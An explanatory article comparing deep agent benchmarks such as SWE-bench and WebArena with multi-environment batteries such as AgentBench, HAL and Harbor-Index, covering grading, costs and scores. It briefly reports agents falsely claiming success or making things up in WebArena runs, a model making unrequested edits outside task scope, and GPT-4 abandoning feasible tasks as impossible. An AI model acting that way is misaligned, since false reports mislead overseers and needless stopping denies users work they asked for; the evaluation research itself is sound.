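# Depth versus breadth in agent benchmarks: SWE-bench and WebArena compared with multi-environment batteries

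## What do depth and breadth mean in an agent benchmark?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring how well an AI agent carries out work that takes many steps. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and uses the result of each action to choose the next one. Earlier tests of language models mostly consisted of questions with graded answers. An agent benchmark also needs an environment for the agent to act in and a way to check what the agent changed there.

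Some agent benchmarks reproduce a single line of work in detail. SWE-bench tests the repair of real software projects, and WebArena tests everyday chores on working copies of familiar kinds of website. Others, including AgentBench, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Harbor-Index, cover many settings with fewer or simpler tasks in each. "Depth-first benchmark" and "breadth-first battery" are convenient names for the two approaches, but they describe only where the builders put their effort. The builders do not use these names, and some might object to them. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists diverse inputs among the benchmark's advantages, and *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also calls its tasks diverse.

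The argument over depth and breadth dates from the benchmarks' release in 2023. *WebArena* (Zhou and colleagues, July 2023) criticised existing environments for over-simplifying the situations they represented. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, August 2023) objected that most agent benchmarks kept to a single environment, which gave only a partial picture of a model across different uses. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez and colleagues, October 2023) criticised coding benchmarks for consisting mostly of self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve.

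### One task from instruction to verdict

The prompt for AgentBench's operating-system tasks includes a worked example that asks how many files are in the directory /etc. The example teaches the format and isn't scored, but the scored tasks run the same way. Before each one, the testing software starts a fresh Linux system inside a container, an isolated space that the testers can discard afterwards. A script then sets up the files, users and settings the task needs. The resulting system is the *environment*. The model receives the *task* as a written instruction, along with the rules for replying. At each turn it must write a thought and then either run shell commands, declare the job finished or submit an answer.

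In the demonstration, the model's first command lists the directory, but the list is too long and gets cut short. Its next command prints one name per line and counts the lines. The system returns 220, and the model submits 220 as its answer. In a scored task, a *grader*, here a chain of scripts, then checks the answer. Each script receives the model's answer and the output of the scripts before it, and the answer passes only if every script exits without an error. By default, a model that goes past eight rounds fails.

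Even this task is ambiguous. The listing includes cron.hourly, which is a directory on an ordinary Linux system, so the count of 220 mixes directories with files. Whether 220 is right depends on what the person who wrote the grader meant by "files".

The *scaffold* is the software that passes the model's commands to the shell, trims the output and enforces a reply format. Many writers call it a harness, but "harness" can also mean the machinery that runs a whole evaluation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the two as "agent harness" and "evaluation harness", and notes that a test of an agent is a test of the model and its scaffold working together. The score therefore belongs to a *model–scaffold system*. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a restrictive scaffold can lower a capable model's score.

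A *rollout* is one attempt by one system at one task. The grader may check the record of the rollout, the environment's final state, or both. The choice matters when an agent's closing message is wrong. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the grader has to check the airline's database to see whether a reservation exists.

The *pass rate* is the share of tasks or rollouts that the grader accepts. It hides some variation, since a system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a system passes 75% of its rollouts on a task and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing three in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, which may matter more to a company serving customers.

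### Fidelity and coverage

*Fidelity* is how closely a task, its environment and its grader match the real work they stand for. A benchmark can match real work closely in one of these parts and less closely in another. WebArena's environment is realistic because its sites run on open-source software of the kind behind many live websites and use data from real ones. Its tasks are less realistic, since annotators invented them under instructions to be creative. One example is to create a Reddit account identical to the user's GitLab account. SWE-bench's tasks are requests that people really filed. Graders can also fail to match real work. Anthropic describes a simulated flight-booking problem in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The attempt failed the test as written, even though it would have left the customer better off.

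*Coverage* is how much of the relevant range of work a test represents. SWE-bench has narrow coverage because its 2,294 tasks all ask for changes to existing code in 12 popular open-source Python projects. WebArena covers online shopping, discussion forums, software collaboration and content management, and adds tools such as a map and a calculator. Zhou and colleagues chose those categories after reviewing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, so the categories reflect what a dozen researchers at one university do online and may not represent what other people do.

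A test can be high or low on either axis. HumanEval, an older set of 164 short programming problems, is narrow and unlike a programmer's daily work. AgentBench is broad, and its eight environments vary in realism. They include a real Linux shell and a real database, but also a card game between teams of fish. A battery can also include a realistic test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) combines nine benchmarks, including a small version of SWE-bench. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports runs of agents on 54 benchmarks, including several SWE-bench variants.

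| Benchmark | Scored tasks | Spread over |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (2023) | 812 | Four kinds of website, plus tools and reference works |
| AgentBench (2023) | 1,091 | Eight environments, with 20 to 300 tasks in each |
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 | 12 Python projects |
| Harbor-Index (2026) | 82 | 29 existing benchmarks |

The counts in the right-hand column are a rough guide to coverage at best, because two environments may call for much the same skills. The builders' intended coverage also matters. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) sort benchmarks into four levels by how general they are meant to be. The first level is a fixed type of problem, such as US grade-school mathematics. The second is one task under changing conditions, such as booking a flight even after the website changes its layout. The third is any task within a domain such as web browsing,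 and the fourth is work across several domains. Of the 17 agent benchmarks they examined, they placed eight at the third level and only two at the fourth. In many cases they had to guess, because the builders had not made the intended level clear. WebArena was one of the unclear cases. It could be a test of particular web tasks or of web use in general, and the same score would support quite different conclusions depending on which was meant.

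### Why the two compete

Nobody sets out to build a test that is narrow or unrealistic. The trouble is the bill. For a benchmark with E environments and T tasks, run on S systems with k rollouts of each task, it comes to roughly:

cost ≈ E × (building an environment and its graders) + T × (writing and checking a task) + T × S × k × (one rollout)

Breadth increases the first term, since a new domain usually needs new infrastructure. Adding more tasks of the same kind can take much less work. Jimenez and colleagues collect theirs with a largely automatic procedure that works on any Python project and needs little human labour. The second term grows quickly when people have to write the tasks. Liu and colleagues estimate that one operating-system problem, with its scripts and checks, takes about two hours. For that environment, one of eight, they brought in eight annotators with programming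 degrees and finished with 144 problems, around half of them from human sources and the rest mostly written by GPT-4.

Rollouts also cost money. SWE-agent, an early scaffold for SWE-bench, capped spending at $4 per task. Kapoor and colleagues calculated in *AI Agents That Matter* that a single pass over more than 2,000 tasks could therefore cost over $8,000, though many attempts would stop short of the cap. Sums of this size discourage repeat runs, and *AI Agents That Matter* also found that agent evaluations rarely included error bars. Jimenez and colleagues had already published a Lite set of 300 tasks, partly because the full benchmark took so much time and money to run.

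The same multiplication applies to batteries. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard took 21,730 rollouts and about $40,000, a little under two dollars each. Shi and colleagues ran 6,627 tasks three times on each of 16 model–scaffold systems, for a total of about 318,000 rollouts and more than $300,000. Each rollout cost only about a dollar, but few research groups could afford that many. Harbor-Index is the affordable version. It covers 29 benchmarks with only 82 tasks, fewer than three from each on average.

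The formula also leaves out the work of getting agents and benchmarks to run together. Each benchmark tends to have its own task format, software requirements and scoring code, and each agent runs in its own way, so connecting m benchmarks to n agents one pair at a time takes on the order of m × n pieces of work. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for the leaderboard. Harbor, the framework that Shi and colleagues extended, defines every task in the same format, with an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. Each benchmark then needs one adapter and each agent one connection, so the work grows with m + n. For 80 benchmarks and 22 agents, about what Harbor supported in May 2026, that means 102 pieces of work instead of 1,760.

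Shared software of this kind has made broad benchmarks much easier to build than they were in 2023. It does not reduce the cost of running a rollout or the effort of writing a good task, and a battery that reuses existing tasks also inherits their faults.

### Three decisions

How much depth or breadth a benchmark needs depends on what someone will use it to decide. When a researcher wants to compare models in general, for example to learn whether a change in training data produced a better one, coverage matters a great deal, because "better in general" is a claim about many kinds of work. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) treats generality, meaning the breadth and consistency of performance across tasks, as the proper basis for all model evaluation. This supports breadth but leaves open which tasks to include and how much each should count.

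An organisation choosing a system for a given job needs to know how well a particular model–scaffold system will do its own work and at what price. A high average over unrelated tasks may be of little use. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues call this downstream evaluation, as opposed to model evaluation, and argue that people often confuse the two. They would leave dollar costs out of scientific comparisons, because prices fall over time and some developers have economies of scale, but a buyer needs to measure those costs.

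Their example is NovelQA, a test of question answering about whole novels. The model receives all the questions about a book at once, but real users would mostly ask them one at a time, and a model that reads the entire novel would have to process it again for each question. Looking up only the relevant passages was about as accurate as reading the whole book. It cost half as much under the benchmark's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when questions came one at a time. A developer who relied on the benchmark to plan a product would have greatly underestimated the savings from looking up passages.

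A researcher and a buyer can draw different conclusions from the same results. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from scientific papers, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard recorded 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 27% for its smaller o4-mini, which cost about a fifth as much. A general ranking puts GPT-5 first because of a difference of about three tasks, but someone with thousands of analyses to run might well choose o4-mini.

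The third decision is whether a developer should release a model. The developer cannot list every way the model will be used, which favours breadth, but a single serious weakness can matter more than a good average, and finding one may take a close and realistic test. Developers publish much of their evidence in a *model card*, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests and results. Longer model cards are often called system cards. A model card usually reports scores from several benchmarks, so it works as a breadth-first battery that the developer chose. Shi and colleagues observe that model releases typically report only a small set of popular benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell whether progress extends across domains or is concentrated in a few well-known tests.

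## How do SWE-bench and WebArena reproduce one domain?

For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected problems that programmers had already solved, along with the tests those programmers had written. Nobody keeps a similar archive of web tasks, so to build WebArena, Zhou and colleagues had to set up the websites, invent the tasks and write the graders themselves. Many of the differences between the two benchmarks come from this.

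### From bug report to SWE-bench task

Open-source projects on GitHub, a site for hosting code, keep a public record of changes to their code. A user files an *issue* to report a bug or request a feature. A programmer responds with a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, which the project's maintainers *merge* if they approve. A busy project therefore has a record of thousands of real problems and their accepted solutions.

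Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 93,000 pull requests from the 12 projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files, which suggests that the programmer wrote a test for the fix. This left 11,407 candidates. For each one, the researchers restored the code to its state just before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the programmer's fix and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294, about one in 40 of the original pull requests.

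Old code also needs old versions of Python and its libraries, which the researchers worked out by hand for each release of each project.

The filters did not balance the number of tasks across projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 850 tasks, and SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, supplied 386. Together they make up more than half the benchmark. Flask, also a web framework, supplied 11.

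For each SWE-bench task, the system under test receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It does not receive the tests or the programmer's fix, which changed about 33 lines on average.

### Following a two-line fix

One of the Django tasks, django-11451, is titled "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None". This function checks a user's login details. In the old code, when it was called without a username, the function looked for one under another name, since some projects have people log in with, say, an email address. It then searched the database even if it found none. The programmer's fix adds two lines after that fallback, which end the function before the search if the username or password is still missing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding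 capabilities* (2026) includes this fix.

To grade an attempt, the testing software restores the old code, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the system's changes and runs the tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the system has resolved the issue. For this task, they need to check that a call without a username no longer reaches the database. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the change, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The system gets credit only if every test in both groups passes. If the software can't apply the changes, even after an automatic clean-up, the attempt scores zero.

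Both groups matter, even for a fix this small. To check for contamination, OpenAI prompted its model GPT-5.2 to recall the fix. The model wrote the right two lines but put them above the fallback, where they would reject any login that arrives under the other name. OpenAI describes the result as the exact fix, which isn't quite right. A test that only checked for the unwanted database query would accept this version, and catching the mistake would require a test that logs in under the other name.

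Jimenez and colleagues describe a real failure of this kind. The issue, from the documentation generator Sphinx, was that one section came out badly formatted when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the researchers had trained for the benchmark, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off failed. Someone who read only the issue and the new code could easily have missed the problem.

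SWE-bench's tests are better at detecting broken features than at confirming a fix. A median of 51 tests per task check that existing features still work, but in about 60% of tasks only one fail-to-pass test, written by the original programmer, checks whether the system has solved the problem.

In the first published results, Claude 2, an Anthropic model, resolved only 1.96% of the tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31%. Neither ran as an agent in the sense used here, because a keyword search selected some files and the model had to write its changes in one attempt, without opening other files or running code. Later systems could explore the codebase and run code, so the rise in scores since 2023 reflects better scaffolds as well as better models.

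### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, is a cleaned-up subset of the original SWE-bench. OpenAI had noticed that some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague to have one right answer, and some tests could fail because of the machine they ran on. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three independent reviews per task, and kept 500. The format and grading method stayed the same.

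Removing vague issues makes a benchmark fairer, but it also removes part of the job. Scale AI makes this complaint in *SWE-Bench Pro*, which presents a harder successor to SWE-bench. Its engineers looked for pairs of consecutive versions of a project in which the later version fixed a bug or added a feature. They kept the two kinds of test from SWE-bench and rewrote the instructions. Each task has a problem statement and a list of requirements, sometimes with the names the new code should use, because a correct fix can fail a test that calls the function by a different name.

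Scale Labs keeps the vague issues that other benchmarks discard, but experts clarify them before the agent sees them. The agent therefore works on code that is closer to professional work than SWE-bench's, with instructions that are probably clearer than most professionals get.

The tasks are also larger. The reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in SWE-bench. Scale Labs divides the 1,865 tasks into three sets according to who can see them:

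| Set | Tasks | Source of the code | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | Open-source projects | Main leaderboard |
| Held-out | 858 | Other open-source projects | Kept back for later checks |
| Private | 276 | 18 codebases from start-ups | Separate leaderboard |

The open-source projects all have licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale Labs hopes this will discourage AI developers from training on them. The start-ups' code is harder to train on because it isn't public.

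In the first results, with every model running in the SWE-agent scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23.1%. On the private code, GPT-5 solved 14.9% and Opus 4.1 solved 17.8%. Scale Labs takes the drop as evidence that unseen code gives a more realistic measure of how well skills carry over. That may be true, but the start-ups' projects could also be harder, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Opus 4.1 ranked above GPT-5 on the private code, but only by about eight of the 276 tasks.

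### Websites that stay the same

Live websites may block automated visitors, and their content can change between tests, so two agents tested a month apart might not face the same task. Zhou and colleagues avoided these problems by hosting their own copies. According to *Environment Maps* (2026), which tests agents on the same sites, the shop and its administration pages run on Magento, the forum on Postmill and the map on OpenStreetMap, while the software-collaboration site is a working installation of GitLab. Zhou and colleagues also created user profiles, so an agent might have a purchase history to search or lack permission to change a page. A script resets everything to the same starting state.

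In WebArena, the agent sees the current page's address and content, along with the open tabs. The content can be a screenshot, the page's underlying code or an *accessibility tree*, which is a compact outline of the page's text and controls. The agent can click, type, scroll, switch tabs or go to a new address. Each control can have a number, so the agent can select "Add to Cart" by its number without working out where the button is on the screen.

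WebArena's researchers wrote 241 templates for user requests and filled in the blanks of each about three ways, producing 812 tasks. Tasks from the same template can differ considerably in difficulty. One requires the agent to make its own copy of a single software project, while another from the same template requires copies of every project belonging to Facebook. In one analysis of 61 templates, GPT-4 completed every version of only four. Still, tasks from the same template call for similar reasoning, so the 812 tasks provide less information than 812 unrelated ones would.

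### Grading a post about cars in New York

In one WebArena task, the agent must post a question on the forum about "whether I need a car in NYC". It has to find a suitable section of the forum, open the form, write a title and some text, and submit it. The grader then finds the latest post and checks that its address is in the "nyc" section and that its text contains the words "a car in NYC".

The grader checks only the outcome, so the agent could reach the form by searching, browsing a list of sections or typing the address directly. Its check on the text is crude. A post reading "Do I need a car in New York City?" would fail, while one reading "Nobody needs a car in NYC" would pass. The grader also checks only the latest post, so an agent that submitted the same question three times would still pass.

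Tasks that ask for information need a different kind of grader. Some answers must match a stored one exactly, while others only have to contain certain words, such as a customer's name and email address. Where answers can take many forms, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the agent's answer meant the same as theirs. They also included some impossible requests, such as one for a shop's phone number that the site doesn't give, which the agent should report can't be done.

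Five computer science students tried one WebArena task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24%, averaging just under two minutes per task. About half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving part of it undone. The human score therefore reflects how careful these five students were and is not an upper limit on performance.

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks. With an added instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 completed only 11.70%, because it stopped on more than half of the feasible tasks.

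### WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified*, a 2025 paper, keeps the original websites but reviews all 812 tasks, clarifying ambiguous instructions and correcting graders that didn't match them. For the one agent tested, these changes reduced false negatives (correct work that the grader had rejected) by about 11%. The paper also recommends averaging results within each template first, so that templates with many versions don't count for more than those with few.

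The new graders require answers in a fixed format. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the guide to the software, gives the example of an agent that must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent answers with 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5, but abbreviates only some of the month names. The grader converts "Jan" and "January" to the same value before it compares the numbers, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the result. The grading doesn't use a language model, and the same answer always gets the same verdict.

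The agent must also state whether its job was to retrieve information, change something or go to a page. ServiceNow gives the example of an agent that is asked to look up data but only opens the page containing it. The original grader could pass this agent for reaching the right page, but the new one fails it.

For many tasks, the software also checks a record of the requests the browser sent to the website. If the task is to open the user's to-do list on GitLab, the record must include a request for the right page. Researchers can use the record to regrade a run later without restarting any websites. The record also exposes some false claims. In early experiments for *Environment Maps*, graders in the original style passed some runs in which the agent had made things up, and could not catch these without the full record.

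But this makes the grading depend partly on how the agent reached the result again. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that can act on a website through its programming interface, without clicking through pages. Such an agent can get the right result without sending the browser request that the grader expects. The researchers kept the corrected instructions and went back to outcome-based graders where they could.

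Even self-hosted websites can become partly unavailable over time. *Web$hell* (2026) tested on 789 WebArena Verified tasks and left out 23 because the copy of Wikipedia they require could no longer be downloaded.

### Scores in late 2026

Scores on SWE-bench Verified have climbed close to the top. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 because of flawed tests and contamination, when the best score was 80.9%. In June, R&D World (2026) listed scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. These scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's review, which had judged about 82 of the 500 tasks to be extremely difficult or impossible as written. If all 82 were impossible, no system could score above about 84%.

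On SWE-bench Pro, the top score rose from 23% to 81% in about a year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports a score of 81.2% for that model, compared with 80% for Fable 5, 79.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude scores are averages over five attempts at each task. The benchmark now barely distinguishes the Claude models from one another, though they still score well above GPT-5.6 Sol. On a newer set of scientific tasks in the same card, Fable 5.1 scored about twice as high as Fable 5.

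In November, Anthropic released another model, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The main results table on the *Claude Fable 5.2* page doesn't include any version of SWE-bench. It has two other coding tests, on which the new model scored 49.1% and 69.9%, leaving more room for improvement.

WebArena is missing from that table and has no section in the September card. Both report versions of OSWorld, a test of general computer use, instead, so neither gives a current figure to compare with GPT-4's 14.41%. Researchers still use WebArena to study how agents fail. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a human review of runs on a 165-task subset. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed 102 runs in the strongest setting examined, often because it got stuck in scrolling loops, answered too early or stopped exploring too soon. A harder successor,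 *WebArena-Pro*, has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications. The best agent tested, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of them.

### What the realism buys

A realistic environment can reveal difficulties that a simpler one would hide. In SWE-bench, much of the early difficulty was finding the code to change. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, or word fragments, the keyword search found none of the relevant files in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the programmer had edited, its score rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. Hiding most of the unchanged code in those files raised it to 5.9%. An exercise in writing one short function would not have measured this difficulty, because the model is given the place to work. Searching was only part of the problem, though, since Claude 2 still failed 94% of the tasks when it was given the relevant code.

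Long tasks also test whether an agent can carry information from one step to the next. One WebArena task asks for a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums. The agent has to find the museums on Wikipedia, use the map to plan an efficient route and write it into a file on GitLab. The grader inspects the file, so a mistake at any stage can spoil the result. Some earlier web benchmarks compared the agent's actions with a stored sequence, so an agent could lose marks for reaching the same result through different steps.

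Jimenez and colleagues argue for depth more broadly, because a "potpourri" of tasks from many domains tends to test one or two narrow skills at a time, and the resulting score may be of little help in judging what a model can do or how to improve it. A single score on a deep benchmark has a similar problem, since two models can get similar scores on one kind of work and be good at different parts of it. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama solved 91, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama did.

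### What even these tests leave out

An agent on SWE-bench can't ask the person who filed a vague bug report what they meant, as a programmer could, because the conversation ended years ago. Later versions still don't let the agent ask. OpenAI's reviewers filtered out unclear tasks, Scale Labs had experts add the missing details, and *WebArena Verified* rewrote ambiguous instructions. These are sensible ways to make grading fair, but they mean that none of these benchmarks measures whether an agent asks questions when it should, which may be one of the more useful things an assistant can do.

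SWE-bench also leaves out code review. In real projects, another programmer normally reads a change before it goes in, and may reject working code because it is hard to maintain. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that tests alone aren't enough, since code from models was often less thorough, efficient or readable than code from people. FrontierCode, one of the coding tests in Anthropic's recent documents, is meant to fill part of this gap. It checks code quality as well as running tests, and fails any attempt that changes files outside the scope of the task. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 solved more of the underlying problems when it had more effort to spend, but its overall score dropped at effort settings above medium because it made small edits nobody had asked for. SWE-bench would accept most such edits as long as the tests still passed.

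WebArena's pages load reliably and behave the same way each time, unlike pages on the live web. In *WAREX*, Kara et al. simulated common website failures on WebArena and two other benchmarks, and the agents' success rates fell sharply. Because they added the failures to controlled sites, the test conditions remain repeatable.

Testing on real websites would be more faithful, but the results are hard to compare. *Emergence WebVoyager* examined one such benchmark and found that unclear tasks and differences in how people ran them hindered meaningful comparisons. Tasks can also expire. *Web$hell* used another benchmark whose questions depend on live pages, and had to drop those whose pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer.

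## How do multi-environment batteries work?

Few research groups have the resources to build eight or fifty environments as detailed as WebArena's, so people who build batteries borrow from existing benchmarks. Three of AgentBench's eight environments come from earlier benchmarks, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and Harbor-Index consist entirely of existing tasks. Much of the work is getting other people's tasks to run together, choosing which to keep and deciding how to combine the results.

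### AgentBench's eight environments

Liu and colleagues tested 27 models in 2023, eight commercial and 19 open. The last column gives the average score of all 27, out of 100.

| Environment | What the agent does | Tasks | What the score measures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answers questions about a Linux system or changes it | 144 | Tasks passed | 10.8 |
| Database | Looks up or edits records with SQL, a database language | 300 | Tasks passed | 13.0 |
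| Knowledge graph | Answers questions from a huge web of linked facts | 150 | Overlap with the correct answer | 13.9 |
| Digital card game | Commands a team of fish against a simple opponent | 20 | Reward in the game | 12.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Works out a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | 50 | Share of the plot uncovered | 3.5 |
| House-holding | Does chores in a simulated home described in text | 50 | Tasks passed | 13.0 |
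| Web shopping | Finds a suitable product in a simulated shop | 200 | Reward for the choice | 30.7 |
| Web browsing | Picks the next click or entry on a web page | 177 | Steps completed correctly | 11.6 |

These scores are in different units. GPT-4's 29% in web browsing is the share of steps it got right, and it may have finished far fewer of the tasks.

The design limits the computation needed. A full run takes about 13,000 model calls, roughly as many as MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models. Each model gets one attempt at each task with a simple prompt. Once the conversation passes about 3,500 tokens, the software drops the oldest exchanges. A household chore takes around 35 rounds, so an agent may lose the record of which cupboards it has already opened.

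GPT-4 came first in six of the eight environments. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model overall, beat it in the database and shopping environments, so a shopping test alone would have ranked the two wrongly for most other tasks.

Testing across several environments also shows that similar averages can have different causes. Models averaged 13.0 in both the database and household environments. In the database environment, 53% of attempts ended because the model's reply broke the required format, and the rules allowed no second try. In the household environment, 64% ended because the model chose an action that wasn't on the list. Many of the database failures may therefore reveal little about whether a model could write the right query, and some of those attempts might have succeeded with a looser scaffold.

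### HAL: nine benchmarks and their prices

By 2025 there were many agent benchmarks, but their results were hard to compare. Kapoor and colleagues chose nine benchmarks for HAL and found that only two had published results for at least four of their chosen models in the same scaffold. They set out to test the missing combinations of model and benchmark themselves.

The nine benchmarks cover four domains. The web navigation benchmarks are Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA, which mixes web searches with reasoning. The software engineering benchmarks are USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, and a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The scientific benchmarks are ScienceAgentBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of published papers. The only customer service benchmark is TAU-bench Airline, in which the agent handles requests from airline customers.

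To join HAL, a scaffold needs only one standard function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL's software starts the environments, often on hundreds of rented machines at once, and records every model call and its price. Running in parallel cuts a job that could take weeks to hours. A search of these records revealed a scaffold that contained some of the test's own examples, and the researchers threw out its results.

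Costs varied widely across the nine models and nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash. An evaluation cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench, compared with more than $450 on Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that testing Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on the entire project, and left it out. Anyone averaging each model's scores over all nine benchmarks therefore has to decide how to handle the missing result.

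HAL ranks systems separately on each benchmark, with no combined score, and plots their accuracy against cost. On each plot, a line called the Pareto frontier marks the best accuracy available at each level of spending. The line accounts for mixtures of agents, since a company could send 30% of its tasks to one agent and 70% to another. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven. A very cheap system can be on the frontier despite low accuracy, so this doesn't mean Gemini 2.0 Flash performed well on those seven.

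The cost-accuracy frontier is most useful when systems have the same accuracy. On SciCode, Princeton University's *HAL* website lists two systems at 9.2%. One uses OpenAI's o3 and cost $111.11 to run, and the other uses the smaller o4-mini in a simpler scaffold and cost $1.74.

Keeping a battery current is also expensive. The team's website now reports 26,597 rollouts, but the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. It has declared CORE-Bench solved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on that benchmark in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, and 95.5% after people corrected the automatic grading. When a benchmark becomes saturated, the battery loses some of its coverage unless someone pays for a replacement.

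### Harbor's adapters

Shi and colleagues took the borrowing much further, with 54 benchmarks. For most of these, an adapter puts the tasks into Harbor's common format.

LAB-Bench is a set of 181 multiple-choice questions about figures in biology papers. The original version just shows a model the picture and the question. An adapter turns this into an agent task by saving the picture as a file in the agent's workspace and telling the agent to write the letter of its answer to answer.txt. The test checks that letter, and the reference solution writes the correct one. The adapter also shuffles the options, because the original order favoured some positions.

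The conversion changes the test a little because an agent now has to open an image file before it can read the figure, and one of the scaffolds in the study has no built-in tool for that.

The researchers themselves label 22 of the 54 benchmarks as non-agentic tests designed for direct questioning. These include school-competition mathematics, trivia and a Chinese law exam. They widen the range of subjects more than the range of things an agent has to do, so the number 54 overstates the battery's breadth as a test of agents.

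Before accepting an adapter, the team runs the reference solutions. If a solution fails its own tests, something is wrong with the task, the grader or the conversion. The scoring script for DA-Code, a data-analysis benchmark, needed 11 corrections before the benchmark's own answers passed.

### Parity experiments

Even a conversion that looks faithful can shift scores by several points, for example because of a different prompt or a newer software library. Shi and colleagues check for this with *parity experiments*. They run the same model with the same scaffold and settings on the original benchmark and the adapted one, normally three times each. They accept the adapter if variation between runs could explain the difference between the average scores.

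In six runs on 100 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, GPT-5-mini averaged 35.7% on the original and 36.3% on Harbor's version. The scores for SWE-bench Verified were further apart, at 56.3% and 54.5% on almost the full set. That gap is small compared with the differences between most models, but it would matter when comparing a Harbor score with a published one at the top of a leaderboard where scores are close.

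Some parity experiments had little chance of finding a fault. The experiment for SWE-smith, a large collection of artificial bugs, used Claude 3 Haiku, which scored zero on both versions. A badly broken adapter could have given the same result. The experiment for CyberGym, a security benchmark, covered only 10 of 1,507 tasks. Even when scores match closely, they come from one model, usually a cheap one, in one scaffold. A stronger model might run into a difference that the cheap one never reached.

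Benchmarks that weren't made for agents have no scaffold of their own, so for most of them the team adds one to a copy of the original and compares the converted version with that copy. A match shows that the conversion preserved the modified benchmark, but not that Harbor's scores are comparable to those published for the original, where a model answered without tools.

### Running 54 benchmarks

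The large study used eight models: three from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. Each ran in its own company's scaffold and in Terminus-2, which works with any of them, for a total of 16 model–scaffold systems. The team ran 1% of each benchmark first, to catch systems that wouldn't start, then 10%, then the rest.

Machines often fail at this scale, so evaluators have to decide which failures count against the agent. Shi and colleagues reran an attempt if an environment failed to start or a company's service went down, but not if the agent ran out of time or refused the task. These rules are sensible, but another team could choose different ones and get slightly different scores.

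### From 6,627 tasks to 82

Harbor-Index, the affordable version, cost less than $300 to run on each system. It is also designed to keep only tasks that are hard for current models.

| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Large study | 6,627 |
| Difficulty filter | 1,311 |
| Automated audit | 307 |
| Human review | Just over 110 |
| Choice by a senior panel | 100 |
| Repairs and final checks | 82 |

The difficulty filter used results from three leading models of the time: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had tried every task three times in each of two scaffolds, for 18 attempts per task. A task stayed if no more than six of those attempts succeeded.

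But models also fail broken tasks, so a filter for difficulty keeps those too. The next stage therefore used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to inspect each remaining task along with records of the attempts. Its job was to check whether the tests covered only what the instruction required, and whether the difficulty came from real reasoning or long work rather than, for example, an unstated rule about decimal places. More than three quarters of the tasks failed this audit. The auditor learned to reject faults such as a database task's "correct" answer being calculated with a faulty distance formula, which meant that an agent lost marks if it calculated the distance correctly.

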